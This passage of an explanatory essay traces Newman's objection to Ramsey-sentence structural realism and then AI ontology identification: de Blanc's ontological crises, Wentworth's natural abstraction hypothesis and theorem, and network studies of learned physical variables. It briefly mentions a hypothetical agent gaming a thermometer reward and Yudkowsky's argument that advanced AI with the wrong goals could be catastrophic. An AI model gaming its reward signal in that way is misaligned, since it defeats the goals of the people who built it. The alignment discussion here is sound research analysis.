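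His correction comes from the last assumption. Demopoulos and Friedman required only that a theory's observational consequences be true, which is weaker. Ketland's counterexample is a theory of arithmetic, where the numbers stand in for observable objects. The theory's "observational" consequences, those about the numbers alone, are all true. With an extra, "theoretical" predicate, it also implies that 0 lacks a certain property, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number, and yet that some number has it. No contradiction can be derived in finitely many steps, but the ordinary numbers cannot satisfy the theory, whatever the extra predicate means, so its Ramsey sentence is false. A real scientific example would probably need infinitely many observable things, so the correction makes little practical difference.

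In a later post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, Ketland adds that the exact result depends on how one separates observation from theory, but that the alternatives give much the same result. The assumption about arbitrary relations matters more, and most attempts to escape the objection reject that assumption.

### The appeal to observation

Zahar and Worrall instead defend the Ramsey sentence as it stands. In *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, Zahar (2004) thinks Russell made an avoidable mistake when he used observations to infer the structure of the world and then described that structure without mentioning the observations. If one keeps the observational terms and fixes their meanings in advance, the Ramsey sentence is far from trivial.

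A medical example shows the simple logical form of Zahar's argument. Suppose a theory states that everyone with a certain rash carries a virus, and that everyone who carries the virus gets a fever. Its Ramsey sentence states that there is some property that everyone with the rash has and only people who get a fever have. This is true exactly when everyone with the rash gets a fever. (If they all do, having the rash is itself such a property.) One patient with the rash and no fever would refute the Ramsey sentence, but no count of the objects in the world could refute it. The sentence also goes beyond any list of cases, since a thousand patients with both symptoms don't guarantee that the next patient with the rash will get a fever.

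This refutes the claim that a Ramsey sentence only states how many things there are. Worrall attributed that claim to his critics in 2007, but Ketland denies in his post that it is Newman's objection. The objection is that a structural realist who relies on Ramsey sentences hardly differs from van Fraassen's constructive empiricist, who believes only that the theory is correct about everything observable. The constructive empiricist already believes that everyone with the rash gets a fever. Zahar replies that an empiricist has no right to believe such generalisations, because observation can never fully confirm them. That may be a good criticism of empiricism, but the structural realist still believes nothing more about the virus than the constructive empiricist does, except perhaps how many unobservable things exist.

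The Ramsey sentence may even lose some of a theory's bearing on observation. Raatikainen, in *Ramsification and Inductive Inference*, revives an argument from the 1950s and 1960s by Hempel and Israel Scheffler. Compare two theories:

1. Everyone with the virus gets a rash and a fever.
2. Everyone with the virus gets a rash and no fever.

Both theories have trivially true Ramsey sentences, because a property that nobody has would satisfy either. But a doctor who sees the rash has some reason to expect a fever if she accepts the first theory, and some reason not to if she accepts the second. Since the two Ramsey sentences are logically equivalent, they can't support opposite expectations.

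Critics of Scheffler answered that the original theories have no observational consequences either, since neither implies that anyone has the virus. Raatikainen follows the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto in replying that a theory can make one observation probable given another without implying any observation by itself. Patients who have both symptoms would then support the first theory over the second. Doctors do seem to reason this way, though how much support the theory gives depends on the rules of induction one adopts.

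### Restricting the relations

Another reply is to count only natural properties, or only causal relations, when saying "there is some relation". The claim that some relation orders Newman's four objects in a line could then be false, so it carries information. For example, if only "heavier than" and "older than" count, and two of the objects match in both weight and age, neither relation orders all four.

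The philosopher Stathis Psillos objected in 1999 that specifying which relations are natural requires knowing something beyond structure. This objection does not seem decisive, because a structural realist could claim that some natural relation orders the objects without claiming to know which one. But she would need a reason to believe that, and the evidence for natural relations among unobservable things is no better than the evidence that green is more natural than grue.

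In 2006 Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested two other changes. The first keeps terms like "has mass", which apply to both observable and unobservable things, and replaces only terms that apply solely to unobservable things. This gives the Ramsey sentence more content, but Newman's argument still applies to the replaced terms. The second adds phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". If the Ramsey sentence states that some property accompanies clicks as a matter of physical law, an arbitrary set of things that happen to be present at each click no longer makes it true.

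Smithson raises two difficulties for the second proposal. First, scientists revise their claims about laws as well as their other claims. Before Einstein, physicists thought it physically necessary for any two massive bodies to obey Newton's law of gravitation, but the law fails for extremely massive ones. The pessimistic induction, which structural realism was supposed to avoid, therefore applies to claims about laws too. Second, it is hard to see how a structural realist could know which phrase to add. A law of nature connects an electron's spin with the force on it in a magnetic field, while a stricter necessity connects being water with being H₂O. Knowing this seems to require the theory's ordinary account of electrons and water, which the structural realist has set aside.

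Smithson thinks the no-miracles argument itself offers a simpler answer. Anyone persuaded by the argument wants structure that explains a theory's success, and an arbitrary set of pairs would not explain why Fresnel's equations succeeded. But anyone who takes this approach still has to say what makes one relation explanatory and another not, which comes close to saying which relations are natural.

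### Dewar's test

Dewar (2017) argues in *Ramsey equivalence* that the Ramsey sentence would not capture a theory's structure even if structural realists were entitled to restrict the relations it quantifies over. If it did, two theories would have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. Dewar checks whether this criterion gives sensible results under three rules about which relations count.

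If every relation counts, the test is too loose, because any two theories pass if their models allow the same observable arrangements and the same numbers of things. Lorentz's ether and Einstein's space-time could then have the same structure just because the two theories predict the same observations.

The test is too strict if an arbitrary selection of properties counts. "Something is charged" and "something is not neutral", where "neutral" means "not charged", are the same theory in two vocabularies. Their Ramsey sentences are "something has a property that counts" and "something lacks a property that counts". In a world where the only property that counts is one that everything has, the first sentence is true and the second is false, so the theories fail a test they should pass.

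A compromise is to count every property definable from those that already count. "Neutral" then counts if "charged" does, and the two theories pass. But the test is now too loose in another way. The Ramsey sentence of "every electron is charged" is "there are properties X and Y such that everything with X has Y". This is trivially true, because X and Y can be the same property. It is therefore equivalent to the Ramsey sentence of "everything is either charged or not charged", even though "every electron is charged" could be false and "everything is either charged or not charged" is a truth of logic.

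The compromise may also amount to the first rule. Melia and Saatsi pointed out that if each object fits some description that nothing else fits, one can define any set of objects by joining their descriptions with "or". For example, if Newman's four objects weigh one, two, three and four kilograms, one can define all 24 of their orders in terms of weight.

Dewar traces the problem to a flaw that no choice of rule can fix. "Every electron is charged" can be translated into a vocabulary with the single word "charged" by using that word for both "electron" and "charged". It can also be translated back, but the difference between the two original words is lost. Comparing Ramsey sentences under the compromise doesn't test whether the second translation undoes the first. Definitional equivalence requires that it does, so Dewar suggests that structural realists stop looking for a sentence that contains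 a theory's structure and instead say when two theories have the same structure. Translation in both directions without loss is a plausible condition. His examples are tiny theories in first-order logic, but they are enough to show that the Ramsey sentence fails as a general account.

### Known relations and worlds made of structure

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. On the first, our knowledge of the external world is what remains when we replace every non-logical term with "there is some relation". As Newman said, this amounts to knowing only how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which object is which. For instance, we might know that "heavier than" orders four bodies in a line without knowing which is the heaviest. This knowledge is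 not trivial, because it rules out worlds in which two of the bodies weigh the same. Lutz therefore takes Newman's objection, on the second reading, to be an expression of structural realism.

The second reading agrees with Newman's remark that statements about structure are important only when they concern a given, definite relation. It works well for weight, which we can observe with a balance, but it helps less with a relation that we know only through a theory, because we must then explain how we came to think of that relation rather than another with the same pattern.

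Ontic structural realists, including James Ladyman and Steven French, hold the more radical view that there is nothing more to the unobservable world than structure. Many of them are motivated by quantum mechanics, in which two entangled particles can have a definite joint state although neither has a definite state of its own. They usually describe structure with mathematical models instead of Ramsey sentences, and some have presented this as an answer to Newman.

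Frigg and Votsis, among others, think a version of the objection applies to models too. As Ketland explains, a mathematical model does not represent the world until someone connects the two. If the connection is only that some physical relations give physical things the same structure as the model, the claim is effectively a Ramsey sentence and is true whenever there are enough physical things. An ontic structural realist can reply that physical relations are basic features of the world, not arbitrary sets of pairs, so few sets correspond to real relations. That would block Newman's argument, but physical relations would then have to differ from other sets of pairs in some way that their pattern alone does not capture.

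### Saying which structure two systems share

Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* suggests that any claim that one thing structurally represents another seems to have a Ramsey sentence as its content. If so, Newman's objection applies well beyond physics. A claim that two systems share structure has little content until one specifies which relations the correspondence must preserve and which maps between the systems are allowed.

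The equivalence of wave and matrix mechanics meets this condition. Von Neumann's correspondence between wave functions and lists of numbers was informative because it was linear, preserved total probabilities, and matched the operators for position and momentum with particular matrices. A one-to-one correspondence alone would not have been informative, since a particle's wave functions can also be paired one to one with the points on a line, which is not a theory of the atom.

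Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories also share structure in a substantial sense, once one specifies what corresponds to what. The motion of the ether corresponds to the electric field, and the ether's density corresponds to a material's response to that field. Under this map, the condition at the surface of the glass and the flow of energy match in the two theories. But an elastic solid can also carry waves of compression, like sound, and nothing in Maxwell's theory corresponds to those, so the map covers only part of Fresnel's ontology.

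Suppose a robot takes one picture from each of ten places along a corridor, and a neural network turns each picture into a different internal state. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair the ten states with the ten places, and each pairing gives the states the same order as the places they are paired with. If any pairing will do, "the states have the same structure as the corridor" means only that there are ten states. Researchers who compare networks with algorithms face the same difficulty if they allow any mapping between the two.

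One remedy is to choose the relation in advance, for example by requiring that pictures from neighbouring places produce similar states. Another is to restrict the map, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do when they define a world model using only simple functions of a network's activity. One might require that some weighted sum of the numbers in each state increase steadily along the corridor. But if each state consists of ten or more numbers, some weighted sum will almost always put the ten pictures in any chosen order, so the researcher also has to check that the same sum gives the right positions for new pictures.

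## 2011 to 2025: from ontological crises in AI to a theorem on shared variables

A goal for an AI system has to refer to something, and the system's model of the world may not contain that thing. So people who want to give one a goal, unlike philosophers, can't leave open whether two theories share an ontology.

### Goals that depend on a model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for cases where an artificial agent replaces its model of the world and its old goal is not well defined in the new one. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, so it can't work out which states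 of the world meet the goal.

*Ontology identification*, a reference article on the same problem, uses the example of an agent meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. If the agent's programmers describe diamond using the physics of 1900, nothing in our universe exactly fits the description, because real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics.

Designers can avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent, always tries to maximise the values arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because programmers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. An agent rewarded whenever a thermometer reads 20 degrees could put the thermometer in a cup of warm water instead of heating the room.

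He tried to translate the goal instead, and tested his method on a small example. The agent's first model is a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc looked for two maps, one from the new places to the old ones and one back, either of which could divide a place's probability among several others. With a good pair of maps, one can translate a new place into an old one, predict the effect of a step using the old model, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The same has to work in the other direction, and for what the agent sees. A program improved the maps step by step from random starting values, and the best of ten runs gave this map from new to old:

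| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a probability of about 1/2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end of the corridor in one model corresponds to the right end in the other, so the agent's goal carries over. Other goals would carry over less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the map would give full value to that place but also half value to the middle of the corridor, which nobody intended.

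De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. He also expected two models of the same reality to be similar. The history of physics gives some reason to doubt this, at least for the parts of a theory that nobody can observe.

Most human goals concern such unobserved parts. In an example from *The Pointers Problem*, an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing her pictures of two possible worlds. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a country she rarely hears about. If the pictures don't show it, she will rank the two worlds about equally, although she would much prefer the one without it. To give an AI her actual goal, its builders would need to connect the goal to whatever in the AI's model corresponds to genocide. They can do this only if the model contains such a counterpart, or variables from which they could infer it.

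### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks it probably will. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) sets out his view as two claims. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far from the system, and that people's everyday objects and concepts are these summaries. The second is that a wide variety of learners will end up using approximately the same summaries.

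His main reason comes from physics. Suppose some balls are bouncing in a box without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about their positions and velocities grows with each collision, until the starting arrangement is useless for predicting the later one. Only quantities that never change, such as the total energy and the number of balls, stay useful, so any predictor has to rely on those. Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but its effect on the rest of the gearbox depends only on the angle it has turned through.

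Wentworth also argues from the success of science. Countless things might affect how fast a sled slides down a hill, including its weight, the wetness of the snow and the phase of the moon. But an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them will get the same speed every time.

Wentworth and Lorell add an argument from language. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if a word could mean anything. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of just ten by ten dots, and a word might apply to any set of them. An example settles only whether the word applies to one picture, so the child must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. This is good evidence that children and adults share a small stock of candidate concepts. It is weaker evidence about machines, since people might share these concepts only because they have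 similar brains, as Quine's innate standard of similarity would suggest.

Readers of Wentworth's 2021 post objected that even people don't all share the same concepts. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage between two islands by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and some thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies. The navigators struggled just as much with charts that show the sea from above. Another reader noted that rival schools of scientists describe the same phenomena in different terms. A third found the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, which may depend on human instincts.

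Wentworth replied that people need not use all the same abstractions. Islanders near the equator, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claimed only that natural abstractions are separate from each other, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. The navigators seem to fit a modest version of his view. One can calculate the direction of the third island from a canoe's position on a chart, so a translation exists, even though neither side found it easily.

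### The case for foreign concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that a capable AI may think in terms that people could not understand. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that nobody knew what GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was thinking, and that its contents were "very likely, incredibly alien". He argues that training on human writing need not give a system human concepts, because words show only the surface of human thought, and the processes underneath are not in any dataset for a machine to imitate.

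He also distinguished beliefs from goals. Training corrects a system that makes wrong predictions, and he accepted that there is something like a single answer to what the environment is really like. But many different goals fit the same training, and a system with the wrong goal gets no such correction from reality. His point about beliefs need not be a concession to Wentworth, since two systems can give the same answers about everything observable while using different variables, as Lorentz and Einstein did.

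In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it fails badly enough, he wrote, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the AI. The AI then could not represent what its instructions meant, and researchers examining it would find only rough correlations with human concepts. He thought a 99% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable in that case. He gave perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about this.

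Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his list. He expected an AI's ontology to match the human one to some extent in the purely predictive parts of natural science, and would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons. He expected less of a match for concepts about action, and the least for concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. One example is "easy to understand", which reflects the thinker's effort rather than a feature of the environment. A machine that never experiences effort might have no such category, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method will solve them. Yudkowsky thought that human values depend heavily on concepts of this sort.

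Another participant in the discussion answered that human behaviour depends on human values, so a system that predicts people well will probably represent those values too. That seems right for a system that has to predict people closely, but the same participant added that an AI can represent someone's values without sharing them. Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether training can reliably give an AI a chosen goal, even if its model contains a suitable concept. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he did not expect training to do so either.

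### When one agent's variable must appear in another's model

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem of 2025 gives conditions under which a concept is certain to have a translation. It concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same data. The data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, which might be observations made at different times or places. Alice explains the data with a latent variable A, and Bob explains them with a latent variable B. The theorem assumes two things about them:

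- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob have the same predictive distribution, so they give every possible combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent fully explains the link between the two parts. For Bob, this means that P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) × P(X₂ | B). Once he knows B, seeing one part would tell him nothing more about the other.

The remaining condition applies only to Alice's latent:

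- **Redundancy.** Someone who sees either part alone can work out A. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent. According to the theorem, Alice can be certain that A is a function of B, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if A is a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams that also track errors, but a shorter argument is enough when everything holds exactly and A takes discrete values. Suppose B has a particular value, and let p be the probability, given that value, that f₁(X₁) equals some value a. Alice is certain that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are equal, and Bob makes the same predictions, so he is certain of it too. The probability that f₂(X₂) equals a is therefore also p. By mediation, the two parts are independent given B, so the probability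 that both functions equal a is p × p. But the functions are always equal, so this probability is also p. Hence p² = p, and p is 0 or 1. This is true for every possible value a, so the value of B determines the value of A.

This half of the proof uses the redundancy of A and the mediation of B. The other half shows that Alice needs redundancy. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, X₂ gives him no further information about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so A must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ too, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

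So no weaker condition on Alice's latent would be enough if she knows nothing more about Bob. A weaker one might be enough if she knew, for example, that his latent was small or simple. She also has to satisfy mediation herself. Otherwise a "latent" that always equals 7 would pass, because anyone can translate it even though it explains nothing.

If Bob's latent is natural too, the theorem applies in both directions, so each latent is a function of the other. The two agents are then like the two networks that stored a planet's position in different coordinates.

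### A coin tossed a thousand times

Real data rarely satisfy these conditions exactly. Suppose Alice believes that a coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, and she treats the first 500 tosses as X₁ and the other 500 as X₂. Given the bias, the tosses are independent, so mediation holds exactly.

To recover the bias from one half, she can guess 0.6 if there are more than 250 heads and 0.4 otherwise. If the bias is 0.6, the number of heads averages 300, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 11, so a wrong guess requires a result more than four standard deviations below the average. Adding up the exact probabilities for both biases shows that she will guess wrongly about 3.2 times in a million. The two halves will lead to different guesses about 6.3 times in a million.

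Now suppose Bob makes the same predictions but has some other latent that explains the link between the halves. For a given value of his latent, let p be the probability that the first half has more than 250 heads, and q the same probability for the second half. The halves are independent given his latent, so the probability that they lead to different guesses is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

This expression equals p when q is 0, equals 1 − p when q is 1, and otherwise lies between the two, so it is never less than the smaller of p and 1 − p. But because Bob predicts the same data as Alice, its average over all the values of his latent is at most 6.3 in a million. For nearly every value of his latent, then, p must be very close to 0 or 1. Someone who knew only Bob's latent could say which guess the first half would lead to, and would be wrong at most 6.3 times in a million. Apart from these rare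 errors, that guess is the bias.

Bob may describe his latent in quite different terms. He might believe that a lump of metal is hidden off-centre in the coin, so that the side it is on reveals the bias. Or he might not believe in any lasting property of the coin, and think that the later tosses somehow depend on the record of the first 500. His latent would then be that record, and counting the heads in it would reveal the bias.

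Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Let ε₁ be the information that the two parts still share once one knows B, and let ε₂ be the most uncertainty about A that can remain after one sees a single part. The uncertainty about A that remains once one knows B is then at most

ε₁ + 2ε₂

Here ε₁ is zero, and a calculation like the one above gives an ε₂ of about 0.000013 bits, so at most 0.000027 bits remain of the original one bit of uncertainty.

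Their own example has two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The variable to recover is whether heads or tails came up more often. This is harder, because a coin with a bias near 0.5 may well give a different answer in each batch. One batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's answer, and the limit is about 0.12 bits. A forecaster who believes the tosses are draws from an urn that gains a ball at every draw, with red for heads, would make the same predictions. The urn's contents after the first batch account for everything that batch implies about the second, so they are a latent of the required kind. They also show whether heads or tails came up more often, since the urn will have more red balls in one case and more black balls in the other.

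The result depends on how one divides the data. If each part were a single toss, it would match the bias only 60% of the time, leaving 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. Even a half containing 50 tosses gives the wrong bias about 8% of the time.

### The ether and the table

The same test applies to the concepts of a physical theory. Suppose a follower of Lorentz's completed theory thinks that the Earth might have any of 100 velocities through the ether, all equally likely. His uncertainty is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. According to his theory, the probability of each result of any experiment is the same at every velocity. By Bayes's theorem, no result can then change his opinion, so he still has about 6.6 bits of uncertainty after any number of experiments.

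Velocity through the ether therefore fails the redundancy condition completely, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone else's model will contain it, and Einstein's model does not. The 1904 version of Lorentz's theory still gave this velocity a tiny observable effect, so it became unrecoverable only when Lorentz completed the theory.

The position of a table does much better. Suppose the table stands in one of ten marked places along a wall, and one camera photographs its left end while another photographs its right. If each photograph indicates the wrong place once in 10,000 times, the two disagree at most twice in 10,000. By the same argument as for the coin, if someone predicts the photographs equally well and their latent explains the link between them, the place can be read off that latent nearly every time. Position is only approximately a natural latent, because the photographs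 also share the light in the room, which a full explanation of the link has to include. But the light doesn't make the position any harder to recover.

Temperature also passes approximately. In a gas at equilibrium, all sizeable portions give nearly the same temperature, and separate portions are nearly independent once that temperature is known. This suggests a partial answer to de Blanc's example. An agent that changed from classical to quantum physics might lose its concept of an atom, but if its new model explained why different parts of a room behave alike, someone could still calculate the temperature from that model's variables. Programmers would do better to define the goal by what the parts of the room have in common than by the movement of atoms.

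### How far the guarantee reaches

Many things that people talk about may not be natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a given set of data may not contain one, even approximately. For example, a person may or may not smoke and may or may not have lung cancer, and all four combinations occur. A natural latent would have to be a function of smoking and also a function of cancer, so it would have the same value in all four cases and could not explain why the two are linked. The rates of cancer among smokers and non-smokers are better candidates, because two large groups of people would give nearly the same rates. So the theorem may cover a general fact about a population but not the corresponding fact about one person.

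Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the data, and the division has to suit the concept. A single atom is not enough to tell whether an animal is a dog or a cat, but a picture of its head usually is. Two people looking at the same animal will probably divide what they see in similar ways, but it is less clear that a system with different senses would.

The assumption that the agents make exactly the same predictions is harder to satisfy. The error bound allows for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for differences between the predictive distributions, and separately trained networks almost never agree exactly. In the coin example, if Bob's probability for any event differed from Alice's by at most one in a thousand, his latent would still give the wrong guess only about once in a thousand times. Wentworth and Lorell have no equally general result for complicated latents.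 But they allow the agents to disagree about other data, so an AI that predicted the weather far better than people do could still satisfy the assumption about furniture.

People who project "green" and people who project "grue" agree only about emeralds examined before t, so they don't meet this assumption for the rest. We therefore can't use a guarantee that covers only the evidence so far to predict how either side will extend its concepts to new cases.

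Even when the theorem applies, A may be a very complicated function of B. If Bob stored the record of the first 500 tosses in a strong cipher, his latent would still determine the bias, but nobody could read it without the key. The theorem therefore doesn't resolve Wentworth's worry that a translation could be too long to fit inside an AI. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and that this is hard. They also point to evidence that separately trained neural networks have similar internal representations, which would make it easier.

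The guarantee also applies in only one direction unless both latents are natural. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, her natural latents must be recoverable from his, but his model may contain any number of other variables that hers does not determine. The theorem allows Yudkowsky's example of a machine that sorts problems by seven kinds of method, and it also allows a machine with no simple variable for "easy to understand", as long as that machine can still predict which explanations people will follow.

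## 2022 to 2026: which theory does a network learn from physical data?

Researchers can test the argument from precedent by training a network on data from a physical system that people already understand, then comparing the network's internal variables with the textbook ones. Several groups have tried this and reached different answers, partly because they built different assumptions into their networks and partly because they looked for different kinds of agreement.

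### Variables from videos and from the history of physics

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021, published in a journal in 2022), Chen, Huang and colleagues at Columbia University started from videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. Each video frame consists of 49,152 numbers, but a pendulum's state needs only two, the angle of its arm and its angular velocity. They trained a network to predict the next frames by first compressing each moment of the video into a much shorter list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. To estimate how many variables a system had, they measured how fast the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. This method gave the correct counts of two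 variables for a pendulum, four for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. A second network then compressed the list to that many variables.

These variables were not the usual ones. Chen and colleagues had to train another network to convert them into the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, with errors of about 6 degrees and 43 degrees per second. For the lava lamp and the fire, they had no known set of variables to compare with. They point out that a system's variables are never unique, and suggest that kinetic and potential energy would also do for a pendulum. That isn't quite right. One can calculate the two energies from the angle and angular velocity but not the reverse, because the energies are the same whichever side the arm is on and whichever way it is swinging.

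Later work confirmed that the learned variables were awkward. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes the space they form as highly disorganized when training does not constrain it. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports that they jump abruptly during a video. Its method produces variables that change smoothly, as human ones do, but they still do "not directly correspond to standard human quantities".

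*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) introduced SciNet, a network that received only the angles at which the Sun and Mars appear from the Earth. It learned to store weighted sums of the angles of the Earth and Mars around the Sun, as in Copernicus's system. But its designers had required the stored variables to change by a constant amount at each step. This nearly forces the network to use angles around the Sun, because Mars's angle as seen from the Earth sometimes reverses direction and so can't change by a constant amount.

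Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, relaxed this restriction. In their network, the variables can change according to any differential equation, which the network learns at the same time as the variables. They tried different numbers of variables and kept the smallest number that did not make the predictions much worse. In four cases the network ended up with weighted sums of textbook quantities:

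| Case | Simulated data | What the variables combine |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | Angles of the Sun and Mars seen from the Earth | Angles of the Earth and Mars around the Sun |
| Newton | Distance of a light body from a heavy one | That distance and its rate of change |
| Schrödinger | The density \|ψ\|² | The wave function ψ and its slope |
| Pauli | Density of silver atoms in a magnetic field | Two wave functions, one for each direction of spin, and their slopes |

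The variables differed from the best-fitting weighted sums by only 1 to 3 percent. By the strictest standard, the network did not share the physicists' concepts because it used different variables, but a linear translation connected the two sets of variables.

That some translation existed is not surprising. Two numbers that contain everything needed to predict the later distances must also determine the present distance and speed. It is more informative that the translation was linear, and in the Schrödinger case one can see a reason for it. The data contained only the density, which I will call ρ here, so the network might have stored ρ and its slope ρ′. In suitable units, however, the equations are

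for the wave function: ψ″ = Vψ

for the density: ρ″ = ρ′²/(2ρ) + 2Vρ

where V is the potential energy measured relative to the particle's total energy. The second equation breaks down wherever the density is zero. A network that has to learn a smooth rule is therefore better off with ψ, whatever physicists happen to call it.

The Newtonian result is less secure. The simulated bodies differed only in their starting distance, so at any moment their states lie along a single curve, which is easier to fit with a weighted sum than scattered states would be. Li and colleagues could also separate the distance from its rate of change, and ψ from its slope, by supplying the network with the information that the true equations were second-order. The same information did not separate the four quantities in the Pauli case.

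### Two formulations of mechanics

Classical mechanics itself has two general formulations, named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton. Both derive a system's motion from a single function. In simple cases, Lagrange's function L is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, and Hamilton's function H is their sum. L depends on position x and velocity v, whereas H depends on position and momentum p. The laws of motion are:

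Lagrange: d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x

Hamilton: dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x

For a weight of mass 1 on a spring of strength 1, L = v²/2 − x²/2 and H = p²/2 + x²/2. Lagrange's law gives dv/dt = −x. Hamilton's gives dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −x, which is the same motion. But as the weight swings from rest at x = 1 to the centre, where its speed is 1, H stays at 1/2 while L rises from −1/2 to 1/2. One can translate between the formulations in both directions, using p = ∂L/∂v and H = pv − L, as long as the momentum determines the velocity.

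Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that could use either formulation. For each physical system, it learns a function S of position and velocity, which may turn out to resemble L, H or neither. A final layer, shared by all the systems, calculates the derivatives of S and multiplies them together in various ways to make 172 terms. The predicted acceleration is a weighted sum of these terms. If subscripts stand for derivatives, the two textbook theories correspond to

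Hamilton: acceleration = −Sₓ

Lagrange: acceleration = (Sₓ − Sₓᵥv)/Sᵥᵥ

One network trained only on a spring relied on about 42 terms, though one would have been enough. But for a spring the second derivatives of S can be constants, so many of those terms were just multiples of x.

### Fifty networks, then a thousand

To test whether separate learners agree, Fu and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of four systems: a spring, a pendulum, a body falling under gravity along a line, and a spring whose weight moves at nearly the speed of light. The networks for each system differed only in their random seed, which determines their starting numbers. For each network, they recorded the weighted terms on 512 examples and reduced them to the one combination that varied most across the examples. The resulting lists of 512 numbers were strongly correlated between most pairs of networks, though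 occasionally with the sign reversed. Fu and colleagues conclude that two AI scientists do agree.

These correlations measure agreement in prediction at least as much as agreement in theory, so they are weaker evidence than they look. According to an appendix, the combination that varies most for these four systems is mainly the true acceleration. The networks had all learned to predict the acceleration, so they would have agreed about it whatever their theories were.

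In a second, more revealing experiment, Fu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on the spring, then added a new system every 10,000 steps until there were six, the last two of them invented. As the number of systems grew, the networks used fewer terms. One network went from using 20 terms for the spring to using 6. Some networks that had predicted the earlier systems accurately failed when a new one was added, and others that had failed at first recovered as more systems were added. This bears on the third standard for sharing concepts, how a predictor handles a new task, because networks that had done equally well on the pendulum differed in how well they handled gravity.

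The researchers then classified each network's function S by fitting it with a weighted sum of the kinetic and potential energies. They counted the theory as Hamiltonian if the two weights had the same sign and as Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. More than 90 percent of the networks were Hamiltonian when the data came from only the spring or the pendulum. On the later systems, most were Lagrangian.

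Distinct groups of theories can persist as long as the data allow both. For the spring and the pendulum, Lagrange's law works exactly as well as Hamilton's, so the early preference must have come from the networks' design and training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a simple explanation for the later shift, which is that the networks received velocities, but Hamilton's laws require momentum. For a slow weight of mass 1, the two are equal, so one can replace the other. For a fast one at position x with velocity v, in units where the speed of light is 1, the acceleration is −x(1 − v²)^(3/2), but a network that treated velocity as momentum would predict −x. At six-tenths of the speed of light, the correct acceleration is 0.512 times that prediction.

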